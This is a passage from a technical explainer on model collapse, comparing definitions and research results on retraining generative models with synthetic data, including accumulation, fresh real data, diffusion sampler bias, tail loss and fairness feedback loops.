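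A strong model is therefore not automatically a good verifier. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* before training, which requires a sample of synthetic answers whose quality is already known. For summaries, a version of p* based on word overlap predicted which selection method would work best. But word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and essays or conversations may have no suitable reference text to compare against. With rephrased web text, a verifier can check the facts against the source document but has no such standard for style.

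Yi and colleagues (2025), cited by Sumit and colleagues, found that the early gains from an outside verifier level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. Success after a few rounds, as in the five-round mathematics experiment, is therefore weak evidence that an imperfect verifier would remain safe over many more.

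## What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is about the word "collapse". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, adapted it from "mode collapse", in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of output. They had first called the effect "model dementia", but changed the name after feedback that it trivialised the illness. Later researchers applied "collapse" to other kinds of damage.

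Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found that they relied on eight different definitions of model collapse. Many never stated a definition, and some switched between several. Three of the survey's four authors have also co-written papers arguing that accumulation avoids collapse, so the survey comes from one side of the debate.

### Eight definitions in three groups

The last two columns of the table give Schaeffer and colleagues' verdicts on the linear regression loops, in which each model labels the data for the next.

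| Group | Collapse means that... | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising error | average error rises sharply and quickly | Yes | No |
| | average error is at all higher than with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| | average error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Changed distributions | variety shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| | whole types of content vanish or blur together | No | No |
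| | rare content disappears | No | No |
| | models produce things that the real distribution does not contain | No | No |
| Weaker returns from more data | error no longer falls with added data as it does with real data | Yes | Yes |

In the regression proof, only two of the eight definitions distinguish replacement from accumulation. Under the four definitions in the middle group, neither regime collapses. For example, the data never lose their spread, because every model adds fresh noise of the same size to its labels. The proof is the clearest evidence for accumulation, but it cannot show whether accumulation protects variety or rare content.

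The first definition is vague, because researchers rarely say how large a rise has to be to count as catastrophic. The third, diverging error, is precise but a poor guide to severity. Under it, the regression loop with ever larger, purely synthetic datasets collapses because its error grows without limit, even though the error takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times the first model's. The noiseless loop with fewer examples than weights does not collapse under this definition, because its error stays below a fixed limit, even though its predictions shrink to zero and the model becomes useless.

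### Worse than what?

Whether error has risen also depends on the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a model with one trained on real data alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* sets a higher standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

In the earlier regression example, the first model's error is 0.1, and ten generations of accumulation raise it to 0.155. By then the pool holds ten batches of data. If all ten were real, the error would be about 0.009, so the accumulated model's error is 17 times as high. By generation 100 it is about 180 times as high, and the ratio keeps growing even though the error has almost stopped rising.

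A developer deciding whether to add synthetic data to a fixed real dataset needs to know whether the resulting model would be worse than the current one. The comparison with an equal amount of real data instead measures what is lost when synthetic text replaces human writing that would otherwise have existed.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and counts any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output as forgetting "by definition". This makes degradation inevitable, an explanation the paper itself calls tautological. The definition is also too broad to distinguish slight changes in a model's predictions from severe degradation.

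### A curve that doubled and then levelled off

In the face experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, where all the data accumulated, the distance from real images roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then seemed to level off. They interpreted this as a delayed decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulation avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. The first group counted any rise in error, while the second counted only error that diverges. This is roughly right, but Alemohammad and colleagues did give a definition, and it falls between the two. They call a process MAD if the expected distance from the real data grows with each generation. A curve that keeps rising towards a ceiling meets this definition without diverging, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote,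 but a curve that becomes completely flat no longer meets it.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, the later paper from Alemohammad's group, resolves most of the conflict by distinguishing "full" MADness, where the distance diverges, from the "mitigated" MADness that results when data accumulates.

The definitions settle the matter only if the curve is flat, and the chart ends at about the sixth generation. In the regression formulas, error under accumulation rises by 2 percent between generations 5 and 6, while error with the larger, purely synthetic datasets rises by 7 percent and keeps growing without limit. A single short run of an image generator can hardly distinguish these two rates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also based their reading on the distance score, whereas the original claim was that quality or diversity would decline.

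### A language model that got worse and stranger

Shumailov and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with OPT-125M is harder to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues read its results as showing that perplexity settled at about 38 to 51, which is 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The range probably covers both versions of the experiment, with the lower values coming from the runs that kept a tenth of the real data.

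This counts as collapse if the definition includes any rise in error. Whether the rise is catastrophic depends partly on the scale used to measure it, because a 50 percent increase in perplexity is only about an 11 percent increase in cross-entropy. Schaeffer and colleagues see no sign that the error diverges, although nine generations are too few to rule it out. They accept that the models collapsed in one sense, because later generations began to produce text that the original model never would.

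Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude that the experiment shows no tail loss. Here the two sides disagree about what the evidence shows as well as about the definition of collapse. The first model scored more and more of the later models' text as highly probable, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite as a reason to think that collapse did not occur. In the *Nature* version, Shumailov and colleagues cite the same pattern as evidence that it did, and they expect the output to end up concentrated on a single point.

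Neither conclusion follows from the scores alone. They measure how probable each piece of text is, so a thousand different ordinary sentences could score the same as one of them repeated a thousand times. To detect tail loss, the researchers would have needed to measure the variety of the output or the models' loss on rare real text.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that researchers report a "model collapse profile", which describes each kind of damage separately. The language-model experiment in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) comes close. It compares training sets with no real data, 10 percent real data and only real data, and measures three things:

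- perplexity on real test text
- entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each next token
- the share of distinct single tokens, pairs and triples in newly generated text.

A model that repeats a few safe phrases could do tolerably well on the first measure and badly on the third.

### What the four positions predict

The four positions use different definitions, so their predictions conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

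| Position | What it counts as collapse | Under replacement | Under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training is destructive | Tail loss, then a distribution unlike the original; or a growing distance from real data | Rare content goes first, then almost all variety | The same changes, but weaker or slower |
| Accumulation prevents collapse | Diverging error | Error keeps growing | Error may rise, but stays below a fixed limit |
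| A constant synthetic share limits learning | Error that levels off above what real data would reach | Each generation adds to the inherited error | Error stays bounded but never reaches what the same amount of real data would give |
| Selection decides | No single definition, usually lower accuracy or quality | Decline without selection, improvement with a good verifier | Also depends on selection, and a narrow reference can erase the tail |

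Some disagreements disappear once everyone uses the same definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had already simulated accumulation in their 2023 preprint, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Over about 1,000 generations of replacement, the error in the standard deviation reached about 1, so almost no spread was left. When all the data accumulated, the error stayed below about 0.2. Shumailov and colleagues described the changes as inevitable "although attenuated", while Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that the same outcome avoids collapse.

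The second and third positions are also compatible, since error can stay bounded and still meet the standard for strong collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold the third position, once used a broader definition. In their regression paper, they describe collapse as performance that degrades as more generated data enters the training set.

Other disagreements remain under any definition:

- **Do neural networks follow the regression result?** Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own face autoencoders kept getting slowly worse under accumulation, and nobody has run such a loop long enough to find the limit.
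- **Does accumulation protect rare content?** Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the definitions not based on average error to what happens to old data. The later work on selection by hospitals and banks covers one case, in which a biased filter erases the tail although all the old data stays.
- **Does the gap between synthetic and real data close?** The floor under the error falls only if generators keep improving.

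Researchers also disagree about which training loops are realistic. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* studies synthetic data that people or expert programs correct before training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it as showing that the share of real data can approach zero if the correction moves the synthetic data towards the real distribution. But they object that each model in that analysis starts from its predecessor's parameters, which keeps the two models close. As of early 2025, they knew of no leading language model built this way.

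They make a similar objection to a method that edits existing text instead of generating new text. Its proof assumes that the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion in every generation. If the number halved each time, for example, the total would never exceed twice the first round's edits, and most of the data would stay real. In the method's own test on GPT-2, the share of edited text declined only slightly.

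### A forecast for leading language models

Schaeffer and colleagues also ask which kinds of collapse are likely when leading developers pretrain models on web data. They make five assumptions:

1. Computing power for pretraining keeps growing. Meta used about 2,000 processors for Llama 1 and 16,000 for Llama 3.
2. Training sets keep growing.
3. Their quality keeps improving, because developers filter better and newer models write better text.
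4. Synthetic data accumulates alongside old and new real data.
5. The real share of the data falls, though it may not approach zero.

They then weight each published result by their judgement of how well its conditions match these assumptions. Based on this weighting, they expect that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor diverge. They regard total collapse as too slow to matter.

They are less optimistic about the other definitions. They expect models to lose some rare content and some whole types of content, but do not know how much or how quickly. They also think scaling laws may change. Synthetic data could relieve a shortage of training text, but each additional token might then improve the model less.

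They acknowledge three objections as valid. One is that their list of definitions may be incomplete, or that they applied it wrongly to some papers. There is some support for the list being incomplete, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues' shorter list includes "collapse to uniformity", which has no clear counterpart among the eight definitions.

Another objection is that too much caution may do less harm than too little. If people publish poor synthetic text without restraint, it could swamp the web and block further progress. The forecast rests on the assumption that the quality of synthetic text will keep rising, so it does not address this objection.

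The remaining objection is that the five assumptions may be wrong, may stop being true, or may ignore important settings outside pretraining. In fine-tuning, for example, developers who train a model on its own answers may well replace the data in each round. The assumption that training sets will keep growing is also uncertain. The three corpora from 2026 described earlier hold between 8 and 13 trillion tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, although none belongs to one of the largest developers. If training sets stop growing, developers can no longer train on everything that accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test loss appears to stabilise in that case, but they do not prove it.

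## Fixed training budgets and a continuing supply of real data

Pure replacement and pure accumulation are extremes. Developers who keep all their old data may lack the compute to train on all of it, and people keep producing new real data. A fixed training budget makes the error larger than it is under accumulation, while fresh real data can reduce the error below that of the first model.

### Training on a sample of everything

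Kazdan and colleagues first compared replacement with accumulation in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had found collapse: Gaussian fitting, kernel density estimation and language model fine-tuning. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 instruction-following examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. In all three settings, the models got progressively worse under replacement, while test loss stayed at a reasonable level under accumulation.

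For a one-dimensional Gaussian with n samples per generation, they also calculated where accumulation ends up. The expected variance approaches

σ² sin(π/√n)/(π/√n),

which is 98 percent of the original variance for n = 100 and 84 percent for n = 10. The expected squared drift of the mean makes up the difference.

Kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each data point, is a partial exception. If the curves always have the same width h, the blurring they cause adds h² to the variance in each generation under replacement, or 100h² after 100 generations. Under accumulation, the total added after t generations is h²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which is only about 5.2h² after 100 generations but has no upper limit. Kazdan and colleagues proved that the variance stays bounded if the width shrinks suitably as the pool grows, which is how statisticians normally choose it.

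They then tested accumulation with subsampling, which keeps the training budget fixed, in the same three settings and in linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five settings, test loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, while under replacement it usually kept rising.

A calculation for the average of the data suggests why. Let P_k be the average of a pool of k equal batches. The model's estimate is P_k + s_k, where s_k is the error from looking at only a sample. The next batch then has its own sampling error e_{k+1}, so the pool's average becomes

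P_{k+1} = P_k + (s_k + e_{k+1})/(k + 1).

Each generation now adds two errors instead of one, but the pool dilutes both. Only the newest sampling error, s_k, affects the current model in full. If the data keeps roughly the same spread, the expected squared error relative to the first model's is as follows.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation with subsampling | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
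| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.91 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | 2.93 | 1.64 |

In this simple case, a fixed budget raises the ceiling on the error by about 80 percent but does not remove it.

### The number and the proportion of real examples

Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real examples or their proportion matters more. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on HelpSteer2, used it to generate 100,000 responses and kept the 55,000 that were short enough. They then fine-tuned new copies of the model on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones.

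The number and the proportion of real examples both mattered for test loss. Considered separately, the number explained 59 percent of the variation and the proportion explained 34 percent. These figures depend on how the researchers transformed the two quantities, and the researchers chose the transformation for the proportion after seeing the results.

Adding about 1,000 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the loss, and some models trained only on real data did better than models trained on mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. Removing synthetic data can therefore improve a model more than collecting more real data.

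The benefit of synthetic data when real examples are few may be overstated. The generator appears to have learned from the whole real dataset, so its responses could contain information from thousands of real examples missing from the small mixtures. The experiment also covers only one round of synthetic data.

### Pooling real and synthetic data without labels

Turgeman and Tirer studied a growing data pool that receives fresh real data in every generation. Each generation fits a Gaussian to the whole pool, treating all examples alike without information about which are real. The next batch comes partly from that Gaussian and partly from the real distribution.

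Let α_t be the synthetic share of batch t, n_t the size of the batch and N_{t+1} the size of the pool after the batch arrives. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

Σ (1 − α_t) n_t/N_{t+1} = ∞.

Each term is the share of the enlarged pool that consists of newly arrived real data. The model recovers the true distribution if the sum of these shares over the generations grows without limit, but some error remains forever if the sum is finite. The same condition determines whether the mean, the covariance and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance converge.

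Only fresh real data pulls the estimate towards the truth, because synthetic data repeats the current estimate, apart from sampling noise. If fresh real data makes up a share s of the enlarged pool, the existing error is multiplied on average by 1 − s. The product of these factors tends to zero only if the shares add up to infinity.

In the opening example, where 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic documents arrive each time, the shares are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so a learner of this kind would eventually recover the truth. Any constant share of real data, however small, has the same effect.

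The share of real data in new batches can even fall towards zero, if it falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) at batch t meets the condition. This is about 22 percent at batch 100 and 11 percent at batch 10,000. A share of 1/√t falls too fast, to 10 percent at batch 100 and 1 percent at batch 10,000.

If real data makes up a share 1/√t of batch t, the total amount of real data still grows without limit. After 10,000 batches of ten samples, the learner has received about 2,000 new real samples, but synthetic data dilutes them too much for them to remove the error. So a growing number of real samples is not enough when the learner cannot tell them from synthetic ones.

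### How quickly the error falls

Convergence can be too slow to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer proved how fast the squared error of the mean falls when all batches have the same size and the same synthetic share α. When α is below one half, the error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, which matches the rate for purely real data up to a constant factor. When α is above one half, the error falls more slowly, as N^(−2(1−α)), the rate that Amin and colleagues also found.

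The threshold comes from two sources of error that shrink at different speeds. New sampling noise averages out at the usual 1/N rate. Error from the earliest models fades only as fresh real data displaces it, and its square falls as N^(−2(1−α)). This older error shrinks more slowly than the new noise once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

The last column below applies Turgeman and Tirer's formula to large batches, with the initial real dataset the same size as each batch. The errors are relative to the first model's.

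| Synthetic share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error | Squared error at generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times | 0.10 |
| 25% | 2 times | 0.17 |
| 50% | slightly more than 2 times | 0.33 |
| 75% | 4 times | 0.70 |
| 90% | 32 times | 1.12 |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times | 1.50 |

Turgeman and Tirer show that when the synthetic share is high, the error rises before it falls, though it never more than doubles. With 90 percent synthetic data, the tenth model is still worse than the first, even though the error eventually disappears. With 99 percent, the error can keep rising until the pool is about 50 times as large as the original dataset. A researcher who runs a short experiment might see only the rise and wrongly conclude that fresh data does not help.

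These rates also show when detecting synthetic data is worthwhile. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, removing all the synthetic data improves accuracy by at most a constant factor. If more than half is synthetic, the benefit keeps growing as the pool grows. With a pool of a million samples and batches that are 90 to 95 percent synthetic, identifying and removing all the synthetic data would improve accuracy about as much as having 1,000 times as many real samples.

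The proof of these rates covers only the mean, but the covariance followed the same pattern in simulations.

### A test on small photographs

Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10. They started with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 real or generated images in each of eight further generations. The table shows the FID (lower is better).

| Synthetic share of each batch | First model | Pool of 15,000 | Pool of 45,000 |
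|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 33.8 | 27.0 | above 27 |
| 100% | 33.8 | – | 39.7 |

As the theory predicts, later models outperformed the first model whenever fresh real images arrived, and a higher synthetic share gave worse results. Without fresh images, the FID rose, but more slowly in the last generations. Removing the generated images would have helped much more at 75 percent synthetic data than at 25 percent. Training on the 15,000 real images alone would have given an FID of 13.8 instead of more than 27.

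The models with 75 percent synthetic data stopped improving after the third generation, which is the main departure from the theory. In the Gaussian theory, the squared error of the mean would have fallen by another quarter by the ninth generation. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible. From the fourth generation on, they also trained each of these models starting from the previous one instead of from scratch. They did only one full run for each setting.

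Systematic errors could also explain the plateau, because they do not average out as the pool grows. Suppose again that each model's output is off by the same amount b from what the model learned, but that a constant share f of the new data is fresh real data. The output's error then settles at b/f, which is four times the original distortion when 25 percent of the new data is fresh.

### Diffusion samplers that stop early

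Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, analyse a systematic error of this kind. The last steps of removing noise from an image are numerically unstable, so developers usually stop slightly early, at a time t₀ above zero. Even if the model has learned everything perfectly, its output is then

e^(−t₀/2) X + √(1 − e^(−t₀)) Z,

where X is what it should have generated and Z is random noise. At t₀ = 0.01, for example, the leftover noise has about 1 percent of the variance of pure noise.

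In their loop, each generation trains on a mix of fresh real data (a share f) and output from the latest model (the remaining 1 − f), and earlier data is discarded. The researchers proved that the models approach a fixed limit, which is a mixture of real content that has passed through the sampler once, twice, three times and so on. The average number of passes is 1/f, so it is two when half of the data is fresh and ten when a tenth is fresh.

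This limit differs from the real distribution unless the real data is already pure Gaussian noise. The loss is greatest for fine structure. Khelifa and colleagues describe a distribution's shape by a series of numbers called Hermite coefficients. Those of degree 1 and 2 capture the mean and variance, and higher degrees capture details such as tails and separate peaks. In the long run, the loop multiplies a coefficient of degree m by

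f e^(−mt₀/2)/(1 − (1 − f)e^(−mt₀/2)).

With t₀ = 0.01, the share of each coefficient that survives is as follows.

| Degree | One pass through the sampler | Long run, 50% fresh data | Long run, 10% fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 49% |

Keeping all the old data would slow this loss but not change its final size. A pool stops changing only when new batches have the same distribution as the pool, and for a given share of fresh real data, this happens at the same mixture whether old data is kept or discarded. Turgeman and Tirer's guarantee therefore does not hold for generators with a constant systematic error.

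Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping a little later in each generation. The bias disappears in the long run if t₀ shrinks towards zero and the models make no other errors, but some bias remains if t₀ settles at a positive value. In practice, the instability near zero limits how quickly developers can reduce t₀.

In their own test on CIFAR-10, the images lost fine detail over eight generations, and lost the most when there was little fresh data. Early stopping cannot explain this loss, because the noise it leaves in an image adds fine-grained variation. The researchers attribute the loss to another problem, smoothing by the trained network.

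*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines such learning errors. It finds that, when errors are small, an error made m generations ago has a weight of roughly (1 − f)^(2m), where f is the fraction of fresh data. With 10 percent fresh data, an error from ten generations ago keeps 12 percent of its original weight. With 50 percent, it keeps about a millionth. But if every generation adds a new error above some minimum size, the gap from the real distribution never closes.

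### Weighting data when the sources are known

Turgeman and Tirer cite two studies of learners that can tell real data from synthetic data and weight them separately. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2026) derives an optimal weighting scheme. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) concerns optimal mixing ratios in regression models with many parameters.

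A simple case shows why synthetic data should get some weight. Suppose each generation estimates a mean from n fresh real samples and n samples from the previous model, and discards everything older. Let w be the weight on the real samples and v the squared error of one real batch. The long-run squared error V then satisfies

V = w²v + (1 − w)²(V + v).

Using only the real samples gives V = v. Equal weights give 0.67v, and the best weight, w = 0.618 (the reciprocal of the golden ratio), gives 0.618v. Synthetic data helps here because it carries information from earlier real batches that the learner no longer has.

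This advantage disappears if the learner can also keep the old real samples. Averaging all the real data then gives an error of v/k after k generations, which is better by the second generation. Weighting is therefore most useful when storage, privacy or cost prevents developers from keeping real data. It also requires reliable labels, which crawled text usually lacks.

### Conditions that demand more real data

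Some guarantees require much more real data than Turgeman and Tirer's. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2024) studied retraining on synthetic data mixed with a fixed real dataset. As Turgeman and Tirer summarise the result, retraining is stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough.

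The need for a large enough share of real data makes sense if training can magnify errors. Suppose the next model reproduces any deviation in its synthetic training data at 1.5 times its size. If a share α of the data is synthetic, each generation multiplies the deviation by 1.5α, so the deviation shrinks only if less than two-thirds of the data is synthetic. The starting point matters because this kind of reasoning holds only for small deviations.

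Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, consider a growing pool of human and synthetic data in which each item is one of a fixed number of possible outcomes. They describe the model's probabilities θ by the equation

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε,

where θ₀ is the human distribution, μ is the number of human examples per synthetic one, τ(θ) is the model's output after the temperature setting, and ε is training error. They prove that the model ends up close to an equilibrium if μ is above a threshold, which rises steeply as outcomes become rarer.

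For 1,000 equally likely outcomes at a temperature of 1, the threshold is more than two million human examples for every synthetic one. This ratio is sufficient for stability but far from necessary. At this temperature, τ(θ) equals θ, so without training error any positive μ pulls the model back to the human distribution.

At other temperatures, the equilibrium itself can be biased. Suppose one of two words appears 10 percent of the time in human text, the temperature is 0.5, and human and synthetic text arrive in equal amounts. In this equation, the word's share of the pool settles at about 5 percent and its share of the model's output at about 0.3 percent. Like early stopping, a low temperature causes a systematic error that fresh data limits but does not remove.

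### Models that learn from one another

So far, each generator has learned from its own predecessors, but the web contains text from many different models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. In each round, every learning model replaces its old training data with new data from its sources. A model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

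Whether models collapse depends on which of them have access to a stable source, which can be real data or a model that no longer changes. A group of models that learn only from themselves or one another has no stable source, so its errors build up as they do when synthetic data replaces real data. Every model that learns from this group, directly or through other models, collapses too. The remaining models do not collapse, even if all their training data is synthetic.

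A constant share of real data is not enough to protect a model from collapse. Suppose a model takes 90 percent of its data from a real source and 10 percent from a closed group whose error grows without limit. The model's squared error then includes about 1 percent of the group's squared error, so it also grows without limit. This problem does not arise in Turgeman and Tirer's pool, because the synthetic data there comes from a model that also learns from fresh real data.

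A small change to the network can determine whether its models collapse. In one example, several models learn from a fixed teacher and from one another, and none collapses. If the teacher starts learning from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and all the learning models collapse, including one that also receives real data directly.

Under the definition, a teacher model that never changes counts as stable even if it is mediocre, and its students can inherit its mistakes without collapsing. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of standard statistical estimators, but not language models trained from scratch. Vu and colleagues (2025), whom the same paper cites, studied regression models that all learn from one another. Their results suggest that this can improve the models but also make them more alike.

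### Can a tiny amount of real data be enough?

Caswell (June 2026) reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* on a study suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent models from degrading. Nine days later, the news site Techno-Science.net published *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* ("How to prevent AI collapse?", 2026), which gives a paper in *Physical Review Letters* as its source. The two articles may concern the same study.

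A claim like this depends on whether the real data is new in each generation and on what counts as degrading. The Gaussian loop with replacement shows how much both matter. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood to 100 samples, some of them new real data and the rest generated by the previous model. The table gives long-run averages over many runs, as multiples of the real variance.

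| Fresh real samples out of 100 | Squared drift of the mean | Variance of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

One new real sample per generation is enough to keep the average variance from falling to zero, so in that sense a tiny amount of real data prevents collapse. But the squared error of the mean is still about 34 times as large as with purely real data, so the model is poor.

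The real sample must also be new in each generation. If every generation reuses the same one, the model's output gradually concentrates on that value, and its variance still falls to zero.

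## What happens to rare content and minority groups

Most of the guarantees so far concern averages, such as test loss or the mean and variance of a distribution. Rare content contributes little to an average, so a training loop can lose a lot of it while test loss hardly changes.

### Losing words from a list

The simplest model of tail loss is a list of words. Each generation writes a text of n words by drawing at random from the previous text, so it copies the frequencies it sees and makes only sampling errors. If a word should appear c times on average, the chance that it does not appear at all is

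(1 − c/n)^n ≈ e^(−c).

The chance that a word goes missing in one round is 37 percent for c = 1 (as with the rare disease in the earlier example), 5 percent for c = 3 and about 1 in 22,000 for c = 10. Under replacement, a missing word never comes back, and the surviving words are at risk again in every round. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared.

| Expected count in the first text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
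|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

These figures do not depend on the length of the text, as long as the word is a small part of it. Words that were at risk in a shorter text are safer in a longer one, but a vocabulary with a long tail has other words that appear only once or twice.

Suppose 10,000 different rare words each have an expected count of one in a million-word text, so together they make up 1 percent of it. About 3,700 of them are gone after one round and 8,400 after ten. The surviving words become more common, so the group still makes up 1 percent of the text on average, and measuring only that share would not reveal the loss.

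Languages with little text are more likely to lose common words. A word that appears 3,000 times in the corpus's text from a large language is safe for many rounds. An equally common word in a language with a thousandth as much text appears only three times, and has a 5 percent chance of vanishing in the first round.

Total collapse, where a single word fills the whole text, takes far longer. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations is proportional to n times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how evenly the words are spread, and equals ln N for N equally common words.

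Population genetics offers a check on this formula. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation of gene copies is a random draw from the one before, which is the same process as resampling words. For large n, *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* (2023) gives the expected time until one type remains as

T = −2n Σ (1 − f_i) ln(1 − f_i),

where f_i is the starting frequency of type i. Each term −(1 − f_i) ln(1 − f_i) is at most f_i, and the frequencies add up to one, so T never exceeds 2n. The entropy formula gives something else, the lifetimes of all the lost types added together. The two quantities agree when there are only two types. With 1,000 equally common words, total collapse takes about 2n generations, while the entropy formula gives about 13.8n.

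The correction makes total collapse about seven times faster in this example, but total collapse remains irrelevant in practice. For the quadrillion tokens of text that Schaeffer and colleagues consider, 2n is two quadrillion generations. They conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Their conclusion holds for total collapse, which they call the most extreme outcome, but rare words start to vanish in the first round.

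Rare words can survive indefinitely if the datasets grow fast enough. If each text is twice as long as the last, a word with an expected count of one in the first text has a 45 percent chance of ever disappearing, and most of that risk is in the first round. According to the genetic theory, growth has to be faster than linear, because with linear growth every word but one eventually disappears.

Unlike this list, a language model can regain a lost word, because it gives every token some probability, and it may also fail to learn a word that its training text contains. The list shows how tail loss happens, but not how fast it would happen in a real model.

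### A dialect that the models never write

Keeping the original data prevents this random loss, but rare content can still be diluted. Suppose a dialect makes up 1 percent of the real data, and developers exclude so many unlikely tokens during sampling that the models never write in it. After they add nine synthetic batches, each the size of the real data, the dialect makes up only 0.1 percent of the pool.

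A model that learns this pool perfectly gives each dialect document a tenth of its original probability. The loss on such a document rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). Only one test document in a hundred is in the dialect, so this adds 0.023 nats to the average loss per document. Other documents become slightly more probable, which reduces the net increase to about 0.014 nats.

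Even a separate test on the dialect might not reveal the change, since 2.3 nats spread over 500 tokens is less than 0.005 nats per token. The change is easier to see in the model's output. Without a prompt or a cut-off, the model now produces the dialect once in 1,000 documents instead of once in 100. A perfect learner could still continue a passage in the dialect as well as before, because only the dialect's share has changed. But a real model with a fixed training budget would train on a tenth as much dialect text, and would probably also get worse at continuing such passages.

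The loss on the dialect also grows without limit under accumulation, as the logarithm of the number of batches, because leaving out the dialect is a systematic error that does not average out. The damage is smaller if the models write the dialect at half the rate they learned. The table gives the dialect's expected share of the training data at generation 10. In the last row, half of each new batch is fresh real data.

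| Regime | Models never write it | Models write it at half the learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 0.002% |
| Accumulation | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Pool with fresh real data | 0.53% | 0.71% |

### Minority groups in chains of image models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) measured what happens to artificial groups of images and to groups of people. They coloured the digits in two datasets, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers), to create a majority and a minority group. They also used two datasets of faces, CelebA, grouped by gender, and FairFace, grouped by race and age.

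In one experiment, a fixed generator produced the images, and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. On the digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and the gaps between the groups widened. On FairFace, where the classifiers predicted gender, accuracy fell from 57 percent to chance within ten generations.

In the other experiment, each image generator also trained only on its predecessor's output. The second column below gives the generation at which the images were no longer useful for training classifiers.

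| Dataset | Images no longer useful | What the later output looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 15 | Shapes like an 8, with both groups still well represented |
| Coloured SVHN | 5 | Shapes like a 3, with the majority group dominant |
| CelebA | 1 to 5 | The minority group fell to 0 percent |
| FairFace | 1 to 5 | Badly degraded faces, but balanced groups |

The group that vanished was not rare, because men and women each make up a large part of CelebA. With FairFace, by contrast, the group shares stayed balanced but the pictures degraded badly. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will dominate.

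A careless evaluation can miss this decline. When they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100 percent and one of the main measures of unfairness was close to zero. The decline appeared only when they tested on held-out data from the original dataset.

Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that training each model only on the newest synthetic data is the worst case. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline. But real data can become skewed too, because people whom a model serves badly may stop using it and then contribute less of the new data. When the researchers simulated this by drawing the real half of each training set in proportion to the previous model's predictions, disparities between groups grew through the real data as well. The guarantees for fresh real data don't cover this case, because they assume that the data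 always comes from the original distribution.

### More bags, but fewer typical ones

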